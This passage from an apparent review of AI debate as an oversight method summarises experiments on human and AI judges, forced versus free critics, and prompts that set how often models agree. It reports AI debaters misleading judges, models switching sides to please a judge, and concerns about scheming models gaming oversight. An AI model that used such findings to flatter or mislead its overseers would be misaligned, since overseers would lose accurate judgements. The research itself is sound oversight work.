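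One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and an American ban from 1973. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no quotation to check and was instructed not to look anything up.

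In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy group of 80, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues ran many statistical tests, which increases the chance of a false positive, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. The debate group's gain remained statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.028.

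That 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The main group's initial accuracy was well below 50%, while the other groups of human judges began at or slightly above it, so bad luck in its first answers may have left it more room to improve. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither increase was significant after correction. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

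The counts behind these percentages show more clearly what an opponent does for a judge.

| | Consultancy | Debate, main group | Debate, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 | 324 |
| Right before the exchange | 41 | 38 | 157 |
| Right after the exchange | 39 | 53 | 190 |
| Abandoned a right answer | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

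The consultant moved people towards the truth and away from it almost equally often. Debate corrected wrong answers slightly less often than consultancy did, but far fewer people abandoned right ones after a debate. The opponent in this experiment may therefore have helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. This pattern is also evidence that the debate groups did not improve by luck, since people who were guessing again would have abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates.

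The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these counts suggest. A significant gain in one group and no significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ. The gain across the three debate groups is roughly 13 points larger than the change under consultancy, but a simple 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 28, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy. The presence of an opponent was also not the only difference between the formats, since people could question the consultant but only read the debates.

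Before the exchange, Carro and colleagues asked everyone a broader question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. In the main group, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who got the broader question wrong, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who got it right. Neither change was significant on its own after correction. In every condition, people who got the broader question wrong still answered the specific question wrong more often than right after debate.

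In another group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But their confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, which doesn't rule out losing much of the benefit.

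Overall accuracy was much lower than the 84% that human debaters achieved in 2023. The earlier judges could check quotations, ask questions and continue until they were satisfied. Judges in the later experiment read at most 600 words of argument and could not verify any of it. Debate therefore seems more useful when judges can test what the debaters tell them, although the two experiments also used different questions and debaters.

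### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges, all chosen to be less capable than the debaters. The table shows the judges' percentage accuracy before and after debate when they had no instructions about what to believe. The last row gives the combined figures for the three groups of human judges.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
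| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| People | 48.5 | 58.6 |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Most of the models gave more right answers than people both before and after debate, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Their training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to gain. Human judges started near chance, so an informed debater could tell them something new. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

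The smallest models also failed because of the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The low scores in the table are averages of the two orders, so much of the decline reflects a bias towards whoever speaks first. A more skilled critic would not remove that bias, but presenting each debate in both orders exposes it.

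To imitate people with mistaken views, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly with the true belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and fell with the false one, from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy, in which Claude heard a single advocate, drew it away from its assigned belief in both cases, as accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. The two opposed advocates in debate gave Claude an argument for whichever side it already favoured.

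Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. Judges in these experiments had instructions to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so one that stayed wrong may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to be persuaded. The results are therefore weak evidence about how debate would affect a real human prejudice.

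### Votes, discussions and judges in the minority

Majority voting improved human judges' accuracy about as much as expected if their errors were independent. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time, independently of one another, their majority should be right 62.8% of the time. These groups were right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the figure to 65.3%, the highest for any human condition, but that is a difference of two groups.

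Discussion had not helped all-human groups, and it helped little more in mixed groups, where 105 people each discussed the debate with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with one model defending each statement. The people's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. Opposition among the judges therefore added little to the effect of the debate.

The researchers could control which AI judges held the majority view. They gave two of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 one belief and the third the opposite belief. When the panel didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time during discussion, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The lone judges with the true belief switched more often even though they had reported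 higher confidence beforehand.

If wrong views win discussions between equals, the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie may not hold for these judges. But the difference was not significant after correction, and it reversed in panels made up of different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, lone or outnumbered judges who held the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time. There is stronger evidence that judges tend to side with the majority than that false views have a general advantage.

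### Judges who already trust one side

People can hold much stronger prior beliefs than they did in the experiments on unfamiliar science. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman, Sheriff Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two AI systems argue opposing sides of factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They tested both human and AI judges, comparing those who held mainstream views with sceptics. Debate helped the human judges here too, though Carro and colleagues report that their own human judges gained more. But Carro's judges started from lower accuracy, so the difference does not show that strong prior beliefs make debate less effective.

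The two studies' results for AI judges diverge further. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges given human-like personas were more accurate than both people and AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues' belief-conditioned judges were close to human accuracy. Both teams used instructions to impose views on the models, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how firmly those instructions override what a model already knows.

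A judge can also favour one side because that side is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Confirmation Bias*. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 supplied an answer to each question, and participants knew that its answers were usually but not always right. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4.

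The suggestions did not help. The group that received them was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted every answer without any research would have done at least as well. Participants ended up less sure of GPT-4's wrong answers than of its right ones, so their research had some value. But even when GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose on average after they looked for evidence.

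The participants' explanations show how this happened. Several treated the absence of contradicting evidence as support for GPT-4's answer, and some of them had relied on its research suggestions to look for that evidence. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions it suggested about the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A critic who gains by exposing an error would have a reason to look elsewhere, which might solve this problem. This experiment had no critic, so it didn't test that.

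Recchia and colleagues tested a one-turn debate in a preliminary experiment. The 192 participants each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw one AI-written argument for each answer. Participants who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, which was significantly better than the group without the debate but not significantly better than the group with it. This is at most weak evidence that opposition helps, and the one-turn format left out the rebuttals that are supposed to expose false claims. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, studied less restricted debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

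The tendency to defer may also explain earlier successes of people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when their final answer was right (4.5 on average) than when it was wrong (5.6). This fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. The same pattern would appear if people talked longer about harder questions, which they may have done. If deference explains the success, it will offer little protection once the model knows far more than the person.

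### Do people become overconfident?

Hearing an opposing side appears to reduce judges' overconfidence but not eliminate it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence under consultancy, where judges hear only one advocate, rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved. The scale runs from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a score of 68 does not mean that the judge expects to be right 68% of the time. Still, judges supervise poorly if hearing one advocate makes them much more confident but no more accurate.

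Judges' confidence after a debate partly predicted whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of answers were right. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the answers, and 75.0% of those were right. Michael and colleagues also found that their more experienced judges gave probabilities that were fairly accurate overall but too extreme when they felt very sure.

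After human judges discussed the debate with each other, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not improve. If an AI developer uses human verdicts as rewards and gives more weight to confident ones, agreement among the judges can make a mistaken reward look more reliable than it is.

Carro and colleagues also found that people who were less confident before debate gained about four to five points more than confident people. The difference was in the same direction however they divided the sample, but it was never statistically significant. Even with roughly a hundred people in each subgroup, an experiment can miss a real difference of this size or produce one by chance. For example, Recchia and colleagues' research suggestions seemed to make participants worse on all three measures in the first wave of recruits, but on none in the second.

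### How strong was the opposition?

These experiments mainly vary whether the advocate has an opponent. In consultancy, the lone advocate, or consultant, also argues to win. Carro and colleagues told their consultant that winning was its primary objective and forbade it to concede or abandon its statement. Their debate format added a second determined advocate on the other side. A better result for debate therefore supports adding an opponent, but it gives no reason to make either advocate more aggressive.

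Experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues come closer to varying the strength of opposition, but they changed the debaters' skill. A more skilled debater puts more pressure on the opponent, but also finds better evidence and explains it more clearly. Neither experiment tested whether people decide better when equally capable debaters are instructed to be hostile rather than mild.

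Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, which developers train to be truthful, might end up arguing for the same position in different words. To create more disagreement, they required each debater to reason throughout from the true or false general belief behind its statement. This kept the two positions distinct, but it also forced one model to defend a falsehood in every debate. Critics in these debates could not tell the human judge that the defender was right.

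## Must the critic object, or should it be free to agree?

When a critic is free to agree with an answer, its choice of side gives the judge extra evidence, which is lost if the critic must attack every answer. In experiments with AI judges, adding a critic that was free to agree clearly improved verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is less certain how people would respond to a critic's agreement.

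### What an objection tells the judge

In an invented example, three critics examine 1,000 answers from a defender, 300 of which are wrong. A selective critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. An eager critic objects to 95% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. A forced critic must object to every answer.

| Critic | Objections to the 300 wrong answers | Objections to the 700 right answers | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after agreement |
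|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| Eager | 285 | 420 | 40% | 5% |
| Forced | 300 | 700 | 30% | never agrees |

The chance that an answer is wrong once the critic has objected is

*P* = *wh* / [*wh* + (1 − *w*)*f*],

where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong answers the critic objects to, and *f* is the share of right answers it objects to. For the selective critic, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If *h* and *f* are equal, they cancel out and *P* equals *w*. The forced critic therefore leaves the judge at 30%, and so would a critic who agreed with everything.

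The eager critic misses only 15 wrong answers, while the selective one misses 60, so the eager critic's agreement is more reassuring. But it also objects to 420 right answers, and the judge has to recognize each of those objections as mistaken. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed error does and how well the judge can check objections.

A forced critic can still help through the content of its objections, for example by naming an input on which a program fails. But if the judge accepts a quarter of false objections, the selective critic causes 35 false rejections and the forced critic causes 175. The forced critic also objects to the 60 wrong answers that the selective critic did not challenge. However, if the selective critic found no flaw in those answers, forcing it to object may only make it invent a flaw instead of identifying the real one.

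### Opponents who had no choice

Early experiments with language models mostly assigned the two sides opposite answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind with nine tasks, 128 questions per task, Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four AI judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but it compared less favorably with a judge answering alone. On text questions with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better without a debate. All these models are now old, so the results are more useful for designing later experiments than for understanding current systems.

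Debate's lead over consultancy comes partly from assigning positions. If the consultant had been free to choose its answer, it would have picked the right one on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 84% instead of 50%.

In *Open Consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which side to argue. He was concerned with AIs that know more than the people questioning them and may be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. Roger argued that the choice can be left even to such a model, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Elasky and colleagues draw on his proposal when they argue that consultancy makes a cleaner comparison if the consultant isn't forced to defend falsehoods.

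Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, disputed Roger's claims that open consultancy is as robust against scheming as ordinary consultancy and sometimes better than debate. He pointed out that he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who hears only one of them may well accept it, but a judge in a debate has to compare the two and can choose only one. This is a good reason to have an opponent, and it also shows a weakness of letting the critic agree, since a judge who hears two models endorse the same false proof has nothing to compare it with.

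Kenton and colleagues assigned positions because they wanted to imitate the worst case for human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones and training doesn't favor the right ones.

In their open debate, only the opponent had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with open consultancy, the judge was much better at noticing when the defender was wrong and slightly worse at recognising when it was right. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how often the defender is right. For example, if a forced opponent made the judge reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers but also 5 more of every 100 right ones, accuracy would fall by one point when 84% of answers are right (0.16 × 20 − 0.84 × 5) and rise by just over two points when 71% are right.

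In the experiment, the defender chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images, so on most questions the opponent had to attack a right answer. On the hidden-article questions, judges were less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other two types, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats. For training, open debate's better detection of wrong answers may be worth some loss of accuracy.

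### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree with the defender's answer, instead of requiring it to object. The judge could see the whole task. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same defender and answer but no critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In each pairing, one model played both defender and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The two Qwen pairings and the gpt-oss pairing worked on the programming problems, and the Gemini and Opus pairings worked on the puzzles.

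Readers can compare the critics' decisions with the invented example. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 when the critic joins, in points.

| Debaters / judge | Wrong answers objected to | Right answers objected to | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after agreement | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 97% | 12% | +14.0 |
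| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 92% | 26% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 85% | 9% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 83% | 21% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 19% | −0.2 |

All five critics were more restrained than the selective critic in the example. Their main fault was agreeing too readily. The Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers it saw.

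Three pairings improved by 14 to 16 points. The estimates for the puzzles are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. Plain accuracy also rose, so the gain doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The judge's errors fell from 19% to 8% of verdicts for Gemini, from 30% to 19% for Opus and from 20% to 12% for the larger Qwen pairing. For the other two pairings, the experiment was large enough to probably rule out a gain of more than about three to five points.

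Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell from 49% under consultancy to 22% with a critic for Gemini, from 61% to 33% for Qwen, and from 70% to 47% for Opus. False rejections did not increase, which is consistent with the critics rarely objecting to right answers.

The Opus pairing shows most clearly what a critic's agreement can contribute. When Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, 21% of its verdicts were false rejections and 16% were false acceptances. Adding the defender's argument for the answer cut false rejections to 3% but raised false acceptances to 28%. Adding the critic's opening statement instead cut false rejections to 1% and raised false acceptances only to 19%. The judge had been too quick to reject answers to puzzles it could not solve. The critic's endorsement, which a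 critic required to object could not have given, was a better guide than the defender's praise of its own work.

### A judge who overruled two correct models

A critic's agreement is useful only if the judge gives it some weight. In one programming task about dividing students into two teams, the program passed all ten tests, and both the defender and the critic described it correctly. The judge still rejected it, wrongly claiming that it corrupted the data by writing to position −1 of a list, which is the last entry in Python. The line above the disputed one prevents this. The judge then traced one example twice and got two different results, both wrong.

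Elasky and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had influenced the judge. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example, treat the defender's arguments as biased, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. This seems to have encouraged the judge to invent counterexamples. The researchers removed these instructions and reran the larger Qwen judge.

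The simpler prompt raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 under consultancy, where there is no critic, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. This reduced the critic's benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3, and Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. About half of the original benefit came from the original prompt making the judge perform worse without a critic.

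The gpt-oss judge, however, scored lower with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often failed to produce its verdict in the required format. Adding a critic still did not help in that judge's pairing. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so the 14- and 16-point gains there could also depend on the wording.

### When does a free critic help?

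Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

The Opus and gpt-oss pairings show why the critic's skill relative to the judge matters. The two critics caught almost the same share of wrong answers, 49% and 47%, and both rarely objected to right ones. Their decisions correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.74 for Opus and 0.73 for gpt-oss. When the judges saw the answer alone, the Opus judge scored only about 0.62, so it could benefit from its critic, while the gpt-oss judge scored 0.79, which was already better than its critic.

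A further test used the same debates but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The benefit of the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, it fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The stronger judge scored much higher than the weaker one without a critic, but about the same in debate. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 across both judges and both prompts, close to the score of about 0.86 that the critic's own decisions would earn. A critic that is free to agree seems to raise a weak judge's score only to roughly the critic's own level.

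Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges checked the critics' claims. They had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 91–100% of the reviewed verdicts when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge did so in 67% under consultancy and 53% in debate. These judges tended to summarise the critic's position as if it were testimony.

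A good objection can help the judge even if the critic drops it, as long as the judge checks it. In one puzzle, the defender submitted a grid with 165 wrong cells and claimed that the output was built from four copies of the input, two of them flipped. Under consultancy, the judge checked only the parts the defender had already explained and accepted the answer. In the debate, the critic disputed that the input appeared more than once, then dropped the point. The judge checked it anyway, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the answer.

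It is hard to say which of the two conditions matters more, because both failed in the same two pairings. There were only five pairings, the more capable models worked mainly on the puzzles, and no person checked Claude's classifications of the judges' behaviour. The test with a stronger Qwen judge is better evidence that the critic's skill matters, but it covers only one pair of models.

The experiment also didn't test the same critic when it was required to object. It therefore measures the value of adding a critic that is free to agree, but not whether that critic is more useful than one that must object. Google DeepMind's 2026 training study, with its two critic prompts, comes closer to that comparison, though training changed how the critics behaved.

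In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 in debate was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's decisions directly and gotten much the same labels. The reason to keep the judge is that the critic may not be trustworthy. But these critics were not trained to win, so the experiment offers little evidence about how well the judges would resist a critic that had learned to agree or object for its own advantage.

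### One objection was enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and that statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, a debate without rebuttals cost about two cents per task, compared with six cents for a full one. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant change in accuracy when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

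More argument from defenders was no substitute for a critic either. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges two consultants, each defending its own answer. The larger judge did not do significantly better than with a single consultant, and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse. An independent check seems to matter more than the amount of text or computing time.

Rebuttals may have added little because the debaters could not change sides. In one puzzle, the Opus critic worked out the correct rule and predicted a row identical to the defender's. It then misread a 6 in the defender's grid as a 7 and objected. The defender quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its mistake. Letting the critic withdraw its objection might have made the rebuttal more useful, although a critic that can't reread a row correctly may not withdraw it. Elasky and colleagues also note that speeches that don't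 change verdicts could still be useful during training, which they did not test.

### When two rival defenders are both wrong

Debate has not always outperformed consultancy when participants could choose their positions. *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which every participant chose its own position. Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and was more accurate in one. The judges were again AI models.

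The worst results came from debates between two defenders, each with its own solution to a programming task. GPT-5-mini played both defenders, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged whether each solution was right and could accept both or reject both. When both were wrong, its verdicts were correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after double consultancy, in which the defenders did not respond to each other. The judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after double consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

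Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. That inference is sound when a question has two possible answers and exactly one is correct, because evidence against one side supports the other, but it fails when both sides can be wrong. Suppose the correct total of a list is 51,200, and one defender says 51,207 while the other says 51,190. Each can truthfully show that the other has made a mistake, so a judge who accepts the winner's answer will accept a wrong total.

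Compared with seeing only the solutions, double consultancy changed 4.6% of the judge's verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% became less accurate. A critic that comments on a single answer avoids part of this problem, because the judge has no rival answer to choose instead and has to decide whether the defender's answer is right.

The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Elasky and colleagues later attributed the 90% figure to faulty programming tasks rather than to a weakness of debate. Their automated check of the benchmark's 1,140 original tasks found at least one problem in 57% of them. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. A range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both defenders wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge reasonably accepted them. The benchmark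 counted these as two wrong answers and two false acceptances.

Faulty tests could explain at least some of the gap between debate and double consultancy. Both formats used the same tests to determine which answers were right, so errors in the tests would not automatically favour either one. But the errors would count against debate if arguing helped the judge recognise good solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. Rerunning the comparison on the corrected tasks would show how much of the gap remains. Until then, the 11% figure is best treated as a warning about rival defenders rather than an estimate of the harm they do.

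### Arguing against one's own belief

A critic that must object sometimes has to argue for a position it would reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes the quality of its arguments. The debates covered moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These have no agreed answer, so the experiment could measure persuasion but not the judge's accuracy.

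The researchers asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145 of the original 300. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters won more often when they argued for their original answers.

In a second evaluation, however, GPT-5 compared individual arguments that the same model had made for and against its original position on the same question. It tended to rate the arguments against that position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also more aggressive towards the opponent. If this holds for critics, requiring them to object could produce criticism that looks better and sounds more combative without being more convincing, and the judge could not treat polish as a sign that the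 critic believed its own criticism.

Belief may not explain the difference in persuasiveness. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position on a question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of which models argued which side. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior views played a substantial part. If the debaters usually shared those views, they would win more often on the side they believed simply because the judge believed it too. The researchers also describe their method of measuring beliefs as relatively weak.

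The experiment also raises a problem with letting the critic choose its side. Before some debates, the researchers described to a model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier answers, and asked it to choose a side. A model that favoured doing one's duty, for example, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. So a critic that is free to choose doesn't necessarily choose the side it believes. If it can guess what the judge wants to hear, its agreement may reflect the judge's views more than whether the answer is right.

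When one debater spoke after the other in each round, the judge also favoured the second speaker, who had the last word, in all but one of the match-ups between models. Critics naturally speak after defenders, so a critic forced to object could win some debates just by speaking last. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect of speaking order on accuracy, so the bias may depend on the judge or the kind of question.

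### Holding debates only where models disagree

Researchers can wait for disagreement to occur instead of creating it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) asked four vision-language models questions about images. They held a debate only when two models gave different answers, and each model defended its own. The judge, a text-only model, could not see the image and relied on the debaters' descriptions and arguments. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both answers.

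The results were better than with consultancy, in which one model defended its answer to the same judge on the same questions. The improvement varied greatly between models.

| Model | Correct on its own | Judge correct after consultancy | Judge correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
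| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The weakest model, Molmo-O, appears to benefit most from debate, gaining nearly 13 points over consultancy, while the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL, differs by less than one point. This suggests that much of the improvement came from hearing a second, often better, model. A judge who hears only Molmo-O depends on its description of the image, but in a debate the judge can compare it with another model's. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of the models answering each other.

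All the consultants except Qwen2.5-VL also convinced the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, how often a model convinced the judge was closer to how often it was right. Adhikari and Lapata then used the judge's written reasons to train an older model, LLaVA-1.5. Its average score on the three sets of image questions rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with reasons taken from debates, but fell to 43.4% with reasons taken from consultancies. This suggests that the better verdicts were useful beyond the debates, although the debaters were not trained against the judge.

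With this approach, neither model has to defend an answer it rejects, and the judge doesn't have to read debates about answers that neither model disputes. The drawback is that when both models make the same mistake, the judge never sees it. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, the two most accurate models, disagreed with each other least. This was partly because they were both right more often, but any errors they shared also went unexamined.

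## What happens when models are told to agree more or less?

Some experiments vary disagreement directly by telling models how readily to agree with each other. They use multi-agent debate, where the aim is a joint answer, so most of them measure whether the group answers correctly. They can show whether an instruction changes how models argue and whether it makes them give up right answers, but not whether a human judge would decide better after reading the argument. Any judge in these experiments is another AI model.

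### The first graded instructions

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They started from a weakness in self-reflection, which is that a model reviewing its own answer tends to repeat itself once it is confident. In one of their questions, a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide, and the model has to work out how many times the small circle turns. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, and a model that checked its own work kept this answer. In a debate, a second model pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which makes 4.

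On 200 questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time on its own, 27.5% after self-reflection and 37% after debate. Two copies of the model took turns arguing, while a third acted as judge and could end the debate once it judged that an answer was correct. The standard prompt was fairly mild. It told both debaters that they didn't have to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer, but it also told the second speaker that it disagreed with the first.

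Liang and colleagues then wrote several versions of this prompt that called for more or less disagreement, and tested them on Chinese sentences containing ambiguous words. The debates produced good translations only when the prompt encouraged disagreement. But the strictest version, with the instruction that debaters "must disagree with each other on every point", led to a measured disagreement rate of 0.988 and did not give the best results.

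Liang and colleagues speculate that constant disagreement polarises a debate and turns it into a contest to win, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that most of a flawed translation is usually right. A debater who has to dispute every point must also attack the correct parts, and the judge may then accept a worse wording. For example, GPT-3.5 translated one of their sentences, about an army destroying an enemy division, as "Eat up an enemy division", in which only the verb is wrong.

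The AI judge may have distorted the results too. It chose the second speaker's answer more often than the first speaker's, by 104 to 87 when all three models were GPT-3.5 and by 124 to 67 when they were GPT-4. Liang and colleagues think this happened because the second speaker was correcting real mistakes. The judge could also have been biased towards whoever spoke last, a bias that Carro, Mester and colleagues later found in a different AI judge.

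### Agreeing 90% of the time

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) varied how much models were told to agree by adding one sentence to their instructions: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". Changing X changed the models' rate of agreement in the first round. A model that sees one question at a time can't keep count, so the percentage can only work as a hint about how agreeable to be.

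In three protocols, Smit and colleagues tested a sentence telling models how much to agree, with GPT-3.5 playing every part. Liang and colleagues designed one of these protocols, Multi-Persona, in which one model answers, a second argues against the answer, and an AI judge decides. In its original form, Multi-Persona did worse on medical questions than any other method tested. Across all the datasets, its debates lowered accuracy compared with the first model's initial answer. Smit and colleagues blame the second model, which was told to disagree even when that answer was right.

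On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, adjusting how often models were told to agree improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. The gain was about 5% for Society of Minds, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own without a judge. Accuracy barely changed for a third protocol, ChatEval. Smit and colleagues then told the models in Multi-Persona to agree 90% of the time and ran the protocol on the full MedQA test of 1,273 medical questions. Multi-Persona rose from last place to first, ahead of methods that don't use debate.

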